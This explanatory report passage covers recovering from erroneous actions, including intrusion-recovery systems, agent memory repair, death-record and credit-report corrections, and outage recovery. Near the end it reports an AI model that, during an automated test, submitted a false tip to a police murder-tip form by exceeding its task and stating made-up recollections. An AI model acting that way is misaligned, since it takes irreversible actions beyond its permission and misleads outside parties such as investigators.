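The idea of storing these arrows is at least as old as Gray's 1981 paper, which describes a proposal by Davies and Bjork for a database that works like an accountant's general ledger. The database keeps the full sequence of each item's values instead of erasing old ones, and it records the chain of dependencies between transactions. When someone discovers an error, a compensating transaction runs, and the system passes the corrected value to every transaction that used the wrong one. In such a database, correcting the late flag would also have corrected the fee.

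According to Gray, the bookkeeping and the expected poor performance discouraged most people who looked at the design. Graham Wood, at the University of Newcastle, showed that the dependency information grows exponentially. Gray gives no details, but suppose four programs read each value and each writes a result that four more programs read. There would be 4 dependents after one step, 16 after two and 1,024 after five. Real chains merge and die out, so this is a bad case, but anyone who builds such a graph still needs a way to limit how far they trace it.

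### Retro: repair by running history again

*Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2010) describes Retro, a system that repairs a Linux computer after a break-in. Retro is meant to put the computer in the state it would be in if the attacker had done nothing and everyone else had carried on. This is restoration as defined earlier, applied to the attacker's action.

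While the computer runs normally, Retro logs the requests that programs make to the operating system, such as reading or writing a file, and takes regular snapshots of the files. It uses these to build an *action history graph*, which links files and processes through the actions that read or changed them. After a break-in, the administrator identifies the attacker's action, and Retro replaces it with one that does nothing. Retro then rolls back the files the attacker's action changed and works through the later actions that touched those files, in their original order.

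Retro compares each action's inputs with the recorded ones. If they differ, it runs the action again and then checks the actions that read its output. If they match, it skips the action and doesn't trace its effects, unless it needs the action to rebuild a file that it has rolled back.

Tracing effects through whole files would still link far too many actions to the attack. Every login reads the password file, so an attacker who adds one account to that file appears to have influenced every later login. Retro therefore also records smaller units, including the function that looks up a single user's entry. If a user called Alice logged in after the attacker added the account, Retro repeats only the lookup of Alice's entry. If the result is the same as before, Retro leaves the rest of her session as it is.

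Repairing the damage from one test attack revealed a less obvious dependency. The number Linux assigned to Alice's new account depended on whether the attacker's account already existed. Recreating Alice's account without the attacker's would have given it a different number, forcing Retro to repeat her entire session. Kim and colleagues changed the procedure to try the original number first.

Retro's developers tested it on ten attacks, and it repaired the damage from all of them without undoing legitimate work. By their count, six repairs needed no human help. In two others, a person had to confirm that a login session belonged to the attacker, and in the remaining two, a person had to redo some of the affected work by hand.

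The input check greatly reduced the number of repairs in some cases but made no difference in others. In one attack, the intruder had changed the administrator's password, and Retro repaired 7 processes, functions and files with the check on and 724 with it off. In another, the attacker had replaced the login program, and Retro had to repair 880 with or without the check because every later login had used the attacker's version. Retro then prompted the administrator to redo each login session, which Kim and colleagues concede would not be practical on a real system.

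Retro's logging slowed the computer by 35 percent on a website for submitting conference papers, and by up to 127 percent on more demanding work. It produced between 4 and 150 gigabytes of logs a day. Retro can't repair an attack after the logs from that time have been deleted, so disk space limits how far back it can undo. Kim and colleagues estimated that a 2-terabyte disk would let the conference website recover from attacks within the past year.

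### Warp: many users in one database

Web applications make the password-file problem worse because they often keep every user's data in the same few tables. If the lender recorded only that the fee program read the loans table, a late mark on one loan would seem to affect every borrower. In 2011, Chandra, Kim and colleagues adapted Retro to web applications in a system called Warp, described in *Intrusion Recovery for Database-backed Web Applications*.

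Warp partitions each table by columns that the application often searches by, such as the title of a wiki page, and tracks which partitions each query reads. If this can't be determined from the wording of a query, Warp treats the query as having read all of them. It also records what users type and click, and during a repair it replays those inputs in a copy of the browser on the server. If an attacker added text to a page that Alice then edited, Warp can remove the attacker's text and reapply Alice's edit. When it can't replay an input, it prompts the user at the next login to choose what to do.

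Warp can apply a security patch retroactively and rerun every request that used the faulty code, so the administrator doesn't have to find the attack. A request that gives the same result as before needs no further repair.

Chandra and colleagues tested Warp on six scenarios with 100 users of MediaWiki, the software behind many wikis, and it repaired all six. Three users had to resolve conflicts in one scenario and one user in another. The table compares three of their repair runs. In the first two, a malicious script ran in three victims' browsers, near the end of the recorded activity in one run and at the start in the other. In the third, the attacker tricked victims into editing pages under the attacker's account.

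| Attack | Page visits repeated | Database queries repeated | Original processing time | Repair time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Script, victims at the end | 14 of 1,011 | 258 of 24,746 | 180 seconds | 18 seconds |
| Script, victims at the start | 14 of 1,011 | 1,800 of 24,741 | 178 seconds | 67 seconds |
| Edits under the attacker's account | 1,005 of 1,005 | 19,799 of 24,578 | 175 seconds | 1,645 seconds |

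Repairing the script attack took seven times as many queries when the attack came first, although the number of victims and repeated page visits stayed the same, because more people had used the affected parts of the database in the meantime. The lender's nine days matter for the same reason, since each day gives other programs more time to read the flag. Selective repair doesn't always reduce the work. In the third row, the patch affected every page visit, and the repair took more than nine times as long as the original activity.

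During normal use, Warp reduced the number of pages the server could handle by 24 to 27 percent.

Both systems work forwards from the cause, which is safe as long as nobody acts on half-repaired records. Warp makes its repairs in a separate version of the database and switches users to it at the end. The lender can't prepare a separate version of the borrower or the bureaus, so it has to stop its programs and work backwards.

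### Aire: repair across services

When one web service has passed an error to another, both have to take part in the repair. *Asynchronous intrusion recovery for interconnected web services* (Chandra, Kim and Zeldovich, 2013) describes Aire, a system built for this. Each service keeps its own log and repairs its own data. The services also attach an identifier to every request and response, so one service can ask another to delete or replace a particular past request, insert one that should have happened, or accept a corrected response. If the other service is offline, the message waits in a queue.

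The researchers' main test connected a login service, a question-and-answer forum and a code-sharing site. An administrator's mistaken setting on the login service let an attacker register on the forum as someone else and post a question containing code. The forum automatically copied the code to the code-sharing site. To start the repair, the administrator cancelled the request that had created the mistaken setting. The login service then sent the forum a corrected response. The forum removed the attacker's account and post, and sent the code-sharing site a request to delete its copy.

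Aire repeated 2 of the 9 requests on the login service, 105 of 2,196 on the forum and 1 of 496 on the code site. The forum's figure was high because the attacker had posted a question early, so later visitors saw it in their lists. Aire's logging added 19 to 30 percent processing overhead on the forum.

A person still had to do some of the work. The forum had emailed its users a daily summary that included the attacker's question. Aire couldn't recall the email, so it sent the forum's administrator a version without the question. In another run, the code site never came back online, and Aire eventually notified the administrator that it couldn't deliver the repair. Aire also can't repair a service that doesn't run it, which is likely the situation at the lender's boundary.

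### Effect graphs for AI agents

An AI agent usually leaves a transcript, which lists events in order but doesn't show which ones depended on others. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, describes how to record an agent's retrievals, tool calls, memory updates and actions as a graph instead. *PROV-AGENT* (2025) connects prompts, decisions and tool calls in a single graph, so that a user can trace a wrong output back to its sources. Building an effect graph requires following the same links forward, from an action to everything that depended on it.

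When a transcript is the only record of what an agent did, *AgentTrails* (2026) reconstructs a graph of dependencies from the order and content of the log entries. The paper notes that no benchmark with known correct answers exists for judging such graphs. Without one, it is hard to tell how many dependencies a reconstruction misses.

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks, found more research on storing and retrieving information than on governing or recovering it.

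*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes the method closest to Retro's. It considers an agent that has stored something false about a user, used it to plan and answer, and perhaps saved new memories based on it. Deleting the false memory leaves those plans, answers and new memories in place. The system therefore follows the recorded dependencies from the false memory and keeps any item that also has support from an unaffected source. It deletes the false memory, stops using the unsupported memories that repeat its content, and repeats only the steps needed to correct the final answer.

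In 150 constructed cases, the agent's new answer was correct 85.3 percent of the time. The best alternative, which asked a language model to judge what needed repair, was correct 77.3 percent of the time and used more model calls. But when the agent used the repaired memory again, the original failure recurred 26.6 percent of the time, compared with 12.1 percent for the alternative. On 50 cases adapted from recordings of agents at work, the new method was correct 68 percent of the time and had a recurrence rate of 5.9 percent. Correcting the visible answer, like resetting the flag, can leave the cause of the next failure in place. Wang and colleagues say their method cannot undo irreversible effects outside the agent's own records.

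### Missing arrows

An effect graph can leave out real dependencies or include false ones. Real dependencies go missing mainly because nobody logged the read. Databases log writes so they can roll them back, but they often log reads only if someone turns that on.

Even a complete log may not show which request caused which change. Many web applications share a small pool of database connections among all their users, so the database's log identifies the connection but not the person using it. In *Ancora*, Peng, Ma and colleagues (2025) link each change to its request by matching the network connection and the exact period in which the request used it. In tests on 10 web applications with up to 150 simultaneous connections, their system reached 99.9 percent recovery accuracy. They point out that earlier systems, which tag requests inside the application, lose track of an attack when it starts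 a separate program, because that program never receives the tag.

Software logs don't record how people use the information they see. Chandra and colleagues give the example of a bank whose website showed a customer a balance of $1,000 when it should have shown $2,000. Warp can replay the customer's clicks on the corrected page without raising a conflict, even though the customer might have clicked something else after seeing the correct balance. A programmer can write a rule that raises a conflict when an important figure changes, but has to know which figures matter.

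Spreadsheets and memory are even harder to trace. Suppose someone at the lender exports a list of late loans every Monday and a colleague calls the borrowers on Thursday. The database records the export as one read, but it has no record of the spreadsheet, the calls or what the colleague remembers about a borrower when a new application arrives. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) uses the term "unwitting opacity" for cases in which the people responsible for a system don't think to record the relevant parts of the process around it.

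People often discover a missing arrow when the old value comes back. For example, if someone uploads Monday's spreadsheet on Friday, the late mark that a clerk removed from a loan on Wednesday reappears. People discover other missing arrows when someone complains, or when they notice a change that they can't trace to any point in the graph.

An assessor can also look for programs that read the flag before anything goes wrong. The assessor can list every account with permission to read the flag and find out what each one does with it. No other account can read the flag directly, but several programs may share an account, and the list doesn't cover copies. Logging all reads for at least a full monthly cycle should also capture the one for the bureau file. Searching other systems for the loan number can reveal copies that neither method finds.

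### Spurious arrows

Adding an arrow for every read makes a recovery system undo legitimate work too. Kim and colleagues compared Retro with Taser, an earlier recovery system that had four settings for deciding which dependencies to follow. With the strictest setting, which followed all of them, Taser undid legitimate work in all six test scenarios. With the loosest, which ignored file contents among other things, it missed part of the attack in four of the six. In two scenarios, none of the four settings was correct.

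Chandra and colleagues report a similar comparison with a system by Akkuş and Goel that traces corrupted data in web applications. For each of four software bugs, the system wrongly included between 82 and 119 items. When the administrator specified which tables to ignore, these errors disappeared for three bugs and fell to 10 for the fourth. But the administrator has to know which tables are safe to ignore, because a wrong guess makes the system miss corrupted data.

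Spurious arrows tend to make the graph noticeably too large. If it connects unrelated customers because their records share a table, the plan for undoing one late mark soon includes unrelated work. Assessors also add spurious arrows when they assume that the action caused whatever came after it. Wang and colleagues leave out purely chronological links when they trace a fault, because a later step may be unrelated and valid.

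The best way to test an arrow is to recompute the item it points to using the corrected value. If the lender's program still sets the limit at $2,000 with the flag cleared, perhaps because the borrower's other debts have grown, the arrow from the flag to the limit is wrong and the limit should stay at $2,000.

Checking for another supporting source is quicker than running the program again, but less reliable. Wang and colleagues keep an item if at least one unaffected source supports it, though they acknowledge that the source may support only part of it. For example, growing debts might have justified cutting the limit to $6,000 but not to $2,000. A check for independent support would leave the $2,000 limit in place, whereas running the program again would set it to $6,000.

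For most operators, a missing arrow is probably worse than a spurious one, because nobody knows to repair what the missing arrow leads to. A spurious arrow wastes time, but someone can still remove it before the undo starts. So it makes sense to start with an arrow for every known read and delete one only when there is evidence against it. Retro similarly records dependencies on whole files as well as on their parts, and relies on the parts only when it can trust the software that tracked them.

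By the same test, an assessor can stop following an arrow once rerunning the dependent with the corrected value produces the same result as before. If an arrow reaches the system boundary, whoever can question the organisation or person on the other side takes over, and the point there stays unknown until that organisation or person answers. If the logs no longer exist, or the money for the investigation runs out, the remaining points are unknown too. An unknown point can't count as restored, so the lender can't call the late mark reversed while points 7, 8 and 9 are still unknown.

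## Checking records held by other organisations

The bureaus' records and the decisions of the banks that buy their reports are two of the unknown points in the lender's graph, and both belong to other organisations. A *third-party record* is a copy or consequence of an action, held by an organisation the operator does not control. The lender can request a change to such a record but cannot make the change itself.

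Resetting the flag in the lender's database does not change the bureau's record, because the bureau works from the file the lender sent. The bureau loads new files on its own schedule, so the late mark stays at least until the next load. If the bureau also keeps each month's status as history, a new file that shows the loan as up to date in April leaves the late mark in March. If the bureau has merged the loan with records from other lenders, a correction with a slightly different name or account number may not match the merged record. Banks buy reports from the bureau, and other companies buy data to resell, so the lender no longer knows who has the late mark.

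A correction has to follow every route the error took. If each organisation on a route updates its records on a fixed schedule, the longest delay is roughly the sum of the intervals. A reseller that updates weekly and a customer that updates monthly could take up to 7 + 31 = 38 days, plus processing time. If one of them misses the correction, the delay has no upper limit.

### What to find out about each recipient

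An assessor needs answers to six questions about each recipient.

1. Who received the record? Delivery logs and subscriber lists are the place to start, but anyone who could download the record without asking also counts.
2. When do they refresh their copy, and do they replace all of it or only apply changes?
3. Does a correction message exist that the recipient's system will act on? An email to a general inbox is a weak substitute.
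4. Who may send it? Sometimes only the person the record describes can start a correction.
5. Do they confirm it? A receipt proves that the message arrived. Looking the record up afterwards, in the way the recipient's own customers would, is better evidence that somebody applied it.
6. Can the old value return, for instance from a backup, another supplier or the operator's own next file?

For the late mark, the lender can easily answer the third and fourth questions, since it can send the bureaus an amended file. The borrower can help with the fifth by ordering a credit report. The first question is the hardest to answer because the lender didn't sell the reports and has no list of the banks that bought them.

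### People wrongly recorded as dead

The US Social Security Administration (SSA) records deaths so that it can stop paying benefits. It keeps the records in a master database, the Numident, and extracts a list called the Death Master File. Federal agencies, banks and identity-checking companies rely on that list, although SSA obtains proof for only some of the deaths reported to it, according to the Social Security Advisory Board's *Social Security and the Death Master File* (2019). A living person on the list can lose a bank account or be unable to get credit.

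Only a small share of death records are wrong. The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Beneficiaries Incorrectly Recorded as Deceased* (2026) reports that SSA added 5.6 million deaths to the Numident in 2025 and found 12,504 of them, or 0.22 percent, to be wrong. Between 2020 and 2024, 24,219 beneficiaries had at least one incorrect death record.

The correction can go wrong before it leaves the agency. SSA holds payment records separately from the Numident, and its staff manual, *Use of Numident Death Data* (2026), warns that correcting the payment record does not automatically correct the Numident, so staff must correct both. The SSA Office of the Inspector General checked a random sample of 175 corrected cases and found two in which staff had not updated the payment records as required. In another 78, staff had not documented why the death was recorded or removed, which leaves an employee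 who receives another report of the same death with less information for assessing it.

SSA gives some federal agencies a full version of the file. The National Technical Information Service (NTIS), part of the Department of Commerce, sells a smaller version to companies it has certified. This version omits deaths that SSA knows of only from the states. According to *LADMF Raw Data Products*, NTIS offers weekly or monthly updates and requires companies that resell the data to take the weekly ones.

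Each of these updates lists only the changes since the previous one, and NTIS's *Frequently Asked Questions* warns subscribers that they must apply every update in order. Suppose SSA deletes a living woman's death entry in the second week of May, and a subscriber misses that week's update because its computer is down. The subscriber can apply every later update correctly and still list her as dead, because no later update repeats the deletion. If she complains to NTIS, the distributor, its *FAQ* will refer her to her local Social Security office, but SSA has already corrected its own record.

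The Social Security Administration (SSA) can also write to a company directly, but the woman has to know which company to name. If she says that a mortgage company used the wrong data, SSA sends her a form and contacts the company only after she signs it. SSA's *Language Exhibits for Erroneous Death Cases* (2023) gives the wording of the letter, which asks the company to change its records but does not ask for a reply. In practice, she has to notify everyone else herself, using a letter from SSA that explains the error.

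Some agencies avoid holding copies of the full death file by using the Treasury's Do Not Pay system to check people against it before paying them. According to GAO's *Social Security Death Data* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, 78 federal agencies and other entities had access to the file this way in March 2025. Treasury keeps the file and sends back matches, so correcting its copy corrects all later lookups, but not the matches it has already sent. When it made its estimates, Treasury received the data weekly and planned to spend $1.56 million on switching to daily exchanges.

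The table applies the six questions to a mistaken death record.

| Question | Treasury's lookup system | A company that subscribes through NTIS | The subscriber's customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who received it? | Treasury, which knows who has access | NTIS has a list of subscribers | Perhaps only the subscriber knows |
| When do they refresh? | Weekly, with daily exchange planned | Weekly or monthly | Depends on their arrangements with the subscriber |
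| Does a correction message exist? | Yes, in SSA's data | Yes, a deletion in a single update | Yes, if the subscriber passes it on |
| Who may send it? | SSA | SSA through NTIS, or by letter with the person's consent | The subscriber, or SSA by letter with the person's consent |
| Do they confirm it? | An agency with access can look the person up | SSA's letter doesn't ask them to | SSA's letter doesn't ask them to |
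| Can the old value return? | Yes, if SSA records the death again | Yes, also if the subscriber reloads an old file | Yes, also if a customer reloads an old file |

The best evidence on whether deletions reach the copies comes from three audits of public websites. The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Personally Identifiable Information Made Available to the General Public* (2008) covers 250 cases in which SSA had deleted a living person's death entry. Auditors searched free genealogy sites between 4 and 43 months after the deletions and could still find the personal details of 71 people, or 28 percent. Subscribers were supposed to buy and apply updates, but nobody enforced this. SSA staff thought enforcement was up to NTIS, which collected the fees, while NTIS staff said the file was SSA's product.

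The figure fell to 6 percent in 2011. The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Follow-up on Personally Identifiable Information Made Available to the Public* (2021) reported that it was below 3 percent. Auditors found none of the 167 people in the sample whose entries SSA had deleted after January 2015. A 2013 law had restricted access to recent deaths, and NTIS had banned subscribers from posting the data online. The number of subscribers dropped from about 1,500 in 2013 to 207 in January 2020. Most of the fall in exposure came before the law, so the law can't explain all of it. A web search also wouldn't find a mistaken death in a bank's private database.

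The current rules are stronger as written. NTIS requires companies that license the file for continuing use to apply all updates, pass the same terms on to later recipients and accept audits. The audit requirement at least gives someone the authority to check the copies.

In April 2025, at the direction of its acting commissioner, SSA added to its death records 6,231 noncitizens whose permission to stay in the country had ended, according to the Department of Homeland Security. That August, the SSA Office of the Inspector General (2025) relayed to a senator the agency's statement that these people had not appeared as deceased in its records since early June. Berwyn Group, a company that analyses the file, saw nearly 6,000 deletions in one release, compared with a usual 200 a week. But its *SSA Reverses Course on April DMF Additions* reports that about 407 of the April additions were still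 there. A later release may have removed them, but anyone who had checked only that the bulk deletion ran would have missed about one addition in fifteen.

The records didn't return to their earlier state either. From June 23, SSA marked these people's records with a new indicator showing that they lacked current immigration status. Deleting the death entries would not undo that separate action.

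Personal accounts show how a false death record eventually affects people, though they can't show how common such cases are. ABC News' *Man falsely declared dead by Social Security still dealing with fallout* describes Ned Johnson, an 82-year-old in Seattle who got his benefits back after two months of calls and visits. He said new problems kept appearing, including deductions from his payments. FOX 4's *Social Security accidentally declares Dallas woman dead four times since 2017* reports that the Social Security Administration (SSA) has recorded Helen Cvik, aged 94, as dead four times, including twice in 2025. Her family has had no explanation. A surviving copy of the record may have fed the error back to SSA, or someone may have made a new mistake each time, and an assessor would need the missing notes to tell which.

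In *Social Security Corrects Tens of Millions of Files*, a news release from October 20, 2026, SSA announced that it had added 17 million dates of death to records that lacked them. Federal and state agencies consult those records, so any mistakes among the new dates will spread in the same way.

### Disputes over credit reports

The Fair Credit Reporting Act, the main US law on credit bureaus, lets the borrower dispute the late mark with the bureau, which normally has 30 days to investigate and must pass the dispute to the lender. If the mark is wrong, or the bureau can't verify it, the bureau must correct or delete it and promptly tell the lender. Without this notice, the lender's next monthly file could put the late mark back.

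To guard against that danger, the Act bars a bureau from reinserting deleted information unless whoever supplied it certifies that it is complete and accurate. If the bureau does reinsert it, the U.S. Code (2017) gives it five business days to notify the borrower in writing. But the safeguard depends on the lender having corrected its own records first. If the lender corrected only the bureau's copy, its staff could see the loan still flagged as late and certify the mark in good faith.

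The lender also has duties under the U.S. Code's *Responsibilities of furnishers of information to consumer reporting agencies*. It must not report information that it knows, or has reasonable cause to believe, is inaccurate. If it discovers that it has reported a mistake, it must promptly correct it with the bureau. If it confirms a mistake after a dispute at one bureau, it must also tell the other nationwide bureaus to which it gave the same information. A lender may still fail to meet these duties, as the Honda case showed.

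The Act does much less to correct reports that banks have already bought. After a deletion, the bureau has to notify earlier recipients only if the borrower asks it to and names them. The borrower can name anyone who received the information in the previous six months, or in the previous two years if they wanted the report for employment purposes. The borrower can find most of the names in the credit report, which lists who has requested it.

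Suppose a bank buys a report on the fifth day of the lender's mistake, and the lender sends its correction on the ninth. The bureau's record is then right, but the bank still has the old report. If the borrower names the bank, the bureau must tell the bank about the deletion. If nobody had noticed the mistake for eight months, the bank's purchase would fall outside the six-month period, and the bureau would not have to notify the bank. A bank that is notified may still leave its decision unchanged.

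Disputes often change a credit report, but they don't settle every disagreement. In a study by the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency, about four in five people who disputed an item got some change to their report. In 2015 the agency followed up with 121 people whose disputes had left something unresolved. It found that 37 now accepted that the information was right, while 84 still believed that at least some of it was wrong. Some of the 84 may be mistaken, since the follow-up asked only what they believed. The follow-up also covered only the credit bureaus' files. The copies that banks had bought could be wrong more often, because nobody routinely checks them.

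### Legal duties to pass corrections on

European law puts more of the work on the organisation that shared the data. Under Article 19 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation that corrects or erases personal data at someone's request must report the change to each recipient of the data, unless doing so is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. The person can also ask who the recipients are. If the lender were in Europe, the borrower would not have to find the bureaus and name them.

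Article 17(2) covers data that an organisation has made public, where there may be no list of recipients. If the organisation has to erase the data, it must take reasonable steps, given the available technology and the cost, to tell others who are processing them that the person wants links and copies erased too. The rule applies only to erasure, so it doesn't help someone who wants a figure on a public page corrected.

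A Belgian case shows how a corrected record can revert. A man asked Proximus, a telecoms company that published telephone directories, to stop listing his number. Proximus complied, but his own telephone company then sent it a routine update that did not mark the number as confidential, and an automatic process listed it again. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Proximus had to inform both the company that supplied the number and the other directory publishers it had passed the number to. A correction may therefore have to be sent to the organisation that supplied the data as well as to those that received it.

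California's Delete Act of 2023 applies to *data brokers*, companies that sell personal information about people with whom they have no direct relationship. Since January 2026, residents have been able to send deletion requests through a single state platform called DROP. Since August 1, 2026, brokers have had to collect requests at least every 45 days and act on each within 45 days of receiving it, so a request can take about 90 days. The first requests should therefore have gone through a full cycle by December 2026. Brokers must report the result of each request to the platform and keep deleting information about the same person as it arrives. These duties make the Act unusually strong both at confirming deletion and at handling data that returns after deletion.

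| Duty | Who has to act | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Notice to earlier recipients under the Fair Credit Reporting Act | The credit bureau, if the consumer asks and names them | Recipients the consumer doesn't name, and older reports |
| GDPR Article 19 | The organisation that disclosed the data | Recipients it would take disproportionate effort to tell |
| GDPR Article 17(2) | An organisation that made the data public and must erase them | Corrections, and copies that reasonable steps don't reach |
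| California's Delete Act | Registered data brokers | Customers who already bought the data, and data that other laws cover, including most credit reporting |

The Delete Act would not help with the late mark, since it exempts information that the Fair Credit Reporting Act covers. It also works by deleting a broker's data about a person, but the borrower may want to keep the record and change one entry.

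All four duties concern information about people, so none of them requires anyone to tell the recipients when a trading system sends out a wrong price or a deployment program publishes faulty code. Only the Delete Act includes a way to find out whether the recipient did what it was asked. The GDPR separately requires organisations to keep personal data accurate, so a European recipient that ignores a correction may be breaking the law, but the operator would still have to find out that the correction had been ignored. An assessor who relies on one of these duties should ask for evidence that the recipient changed its record, because knowing that the operator notified everyone the law requires doesn't answer the fifth question on the list.

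### Leaked passwords, cached pages and permanent logs

Technical systems have similar problems, and sometimes better remedies. Suppose an AI agent at the lender publishes code in a public repository, and one of the files contains the password to the loan database. Git, the program that most such repositories use, keeps earlier versions, so deleting the file leaves the password in the history. The lender can rewrite the history of its own repository, but this doesn't change copies that other people have downloaded. On GitHub, a site for sharing code, the password may also survive in other users' linked copies and in stored views of the old version.

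The lender should change the password first. It can't retrieve the copies, but it controls the database that accepts the password, so the change makes them useless. It then has to read the database's access log from the moment of publication, because somebody may have used the password before the change. If somebody used it to read borrowers' files, the lender has a second disclosure to deal with, and it can't fix that one the same way because borrowers can't change their dates of birth.

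When a website sends a page, it can tell the browser how long to keep a cached copy, perhaps 24 hours. If the lender publishes a wrong fee at 9:00 and corrects it at 9:05, a browser that loaded the page at 9:04 may go on showing the wrong fee until 9:04 the next day. The lender can clear copies on the servers it pays to distribute its pages, but it can't send a correction to a browser that doesn't contact it. It can limit how long a mistake lasts in browsers by choosing a shorter period before it publishes anything. Web archives, by contrast, keep old pages on purpose.

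Some public logs make removal impossible by design. Websites prove their identity to browsers with certificates, and the companies that issue these generally record them in public logs so that anyone can spot a false one. Each log uses a *hash*, a short value computed from data that changes if the data change. For four entries a, b, c and d, the log's overall value is

root = H(H(H(a), H(b)), H(H(c), H(d)))

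where H is the hash function. The log's operator signs the root and publishes it. Changing or removing b would change the root, and anyone who had kept the old one could detect it. As the log grows, its operator can prove that each new root includes all the earlier entries.

If an automated system obtains a certificate by mistake, its operator can have the certificate revoked, but the entry in the public log stays. Revocation is a separate message that protects only people whose software checks for it. If the certificate contains the name of an unannounced product, revoking it doesn't hide the name. The log is useful because nobody can quietly edit it, including the person who made the mistake.

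### Why a disclosure can't be undone

In each of these cases the operator can *contain* the disclosure by limiting how many more people get the information or what they can do with it. Undoing the disclosure would require every copy to be gone and everyone who read the information to have forgotten it. An operator can't inspect every copy, and a promise to delete one is hard to verify.

The death file had this problem too, because it exposed living people's names, birth dates and Social Security numbers. By 2007 this had happened to more than 20,000 people who were still receiving benefits. The SSA Office of the Inspector General found that deleting their entries kept them out of later versions but had no effect on the data already sent out. Correcting a record to show that someone is alive therefore leaves their Social Security number exposed.

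Delaying the release of entries would have worked better than deleting mistaken ones afterwards. For 12,187 of the deletions, auditors could tell when SSA had added the mistaken entry, and in 90 percent of these cases SSA had removed it within a year. The auditors recommended delaying updates to public customers, such as genealogists, by at least a year. On those figures, the delay would have kept about nine in ten of the mistaken entries from reaching these customers. Gray's advice to postpone real actions until a transaction commits follows the same reasoning, though SSA would have been waiting for errors to come to light.

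A disclosure can be almost completely undone if the recipient deletes the message unopened. But the sender has to rely on the recipient to do this, and usually learns only afterwards, if at all, whether anyone opened it.

On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, filled in a tip form on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. It wrote that it might have information and recalled seeing someone who matched the description. The model was running in an automated test in which it made up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and performed them. Anthropic's October report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, describes the incident. As quoted in The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, the company had told the model never to log in, enter personal data or "submit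 anything destructive", but its instructions "did not rule out form submissions".

Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, 72 days later, and told the police on October 7. The police had not known about it. They searched the site's tip records and found it marked as spam and never forwarded, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026). Officials did not explain why it had gone to spam. Anthropic judged that this and the other incidents in its report had minimal real-world impact, but the police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip unacceptable.

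Both positions are reasonable. Under Waghmare and Sufi's rule, deliberately delivering content to an outsider is R4, so the tip was irreversible once the model submitted the form, even though it seems to have done very little harm. The police's spam filter contained it, but Anthropic could not have counted on that. If the tip had reached investigators, they would have had it for 81 days before Anthropic told them it was false. Being able to send a correction would not have helped for the first 72 of those days, because Anthropic did not yet know there was anything to correct.

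Anthropic ended the test process and added a further validation step for future tests, according to the police statement in the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026). Those measures make another false tip less likely, but it is up to the police to decide what to do about the one in the tip records.

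## Checking processes and people that acted on the change

Suppose the bureaus and banks have all corrected their copies of the late mark, and the lender has restored the $8,000 card limit. During the nine days before that, a garage refused the borrower's card, so the borrower took out a $600 high-interest loan from another company to repair a car. The borrower still owes the $600 plus interest, because that debt no longer depends on the late mark and removing the mark doesn't cancel it.

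The same thing happens to machines and organisations. A computer can get stuck in a state it can't leave without help, and an overloaded network can create enough extra work to stay overloaded. A trader who relied on one deal may be unable to get out of a related one, and a refund doesn't return a house that someone has already lost.

### Machines that can't recover on their own

CrowdStrike's Falcon software detects attacks on computers. Its *sensor*, the part that runs on each computer, regularly downloads new instructions about what to look for. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released one such update for Windows at 04:09 UTC on July 19, 2024. The update made computers crash, and CrowdStrike withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27, according to a Cybersecurity Dive report on the company's filing with the US Securities and Exchange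 Commission (SEC).

Withdrawing the update stopped it from reaching more computers but didn't repair those that already had the faulty file. A computer had to stay online long enough to download the replacement, and many crashed each time they started. CrowdStrike's *Statement on Falcon Content Update for Windows Hosts* gave manual steps for these machines. Someone had to start each one in a limited mode and delete the file.

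Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices. Doan and Day's *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1%* (2024) reported that this was under 1 percent of all Windows machines. If each affected device had needed 15 minutes of a technician's time, the repairs would have taken about 2.1 million hours. The real figure was presumably lower, since some machines were able to download the replacement.

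CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) tracked the recovery by reporting the number of Windows sensors online as a percentage of the number before the update. This was over 97 percent by the afternoon of July 24 and about 99 percent by the afternoon of July 29. By the second measurement, almost 11 days had passed since the company withdrew the update, about 200 times as long as the update had been available.

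These percentages cover all of the company's Windows sensors, including those on machines that never crashed. If a quarter of the sensors had gone down, for example, 3 percent of the total still offline would mean 12 percent of the crashed machines. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) notes that the number of connected sensors normally varies by about 1 percent from week to week, so 99 percent could mean either a full recovery or that one machine in a hundred was still down.

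Before allowing an action like this, an assessor can ask what the machine needs to receive the undo and whether the action could remove it. A wrong network setting can cut the connection needed to send the correct one. A faulty change to a login system can lock out the staff who would have reversed it. In both cases, the operator needs another way in that doesn't depend on what the action changed.

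### Overload that continues after its cause

A system can also stay in a bad state while every part of it is running. *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) calls this a *metastable failure*. A temporary trigger overloads the system, and the system's response creates more work, which keeps it overloaded after the trigger has gone.

When a program sends a request and gets no answer in time, it usually sends the request again. Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022) studied failures involving such retries in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*. Their conference slides give the example of a server that normally gets 700 requests a second and can handle 1,000.

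| Stage | Requests arriving per second | Requests the server can handle per second |
|---|---|---|
| Normal running | 700 | 1,000 |
| Other work slows the server | 700 | 600 |
| Clients send each request twice | 1,400 | 600 |
| The other work stops | 1,400 | 1,000 |

In the last row, the server has all its capacity back and customer demand is no higher than it was at the start. The server is still overloaded, though, so requests keep timing out and clients keep sending them twice. Checking the server's settings would not reveal this.

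To end the overload, the operator has to reduce the load below its normal level, because restoring the old capacity is not enough. If each request arrives twice, the total is below 1,000 per second only when there are fewer than 500 original requests, so the operator would have to turn away more than 200 of the 700 original requests each second until the retries stopped. The real number depends on how often clients retry.

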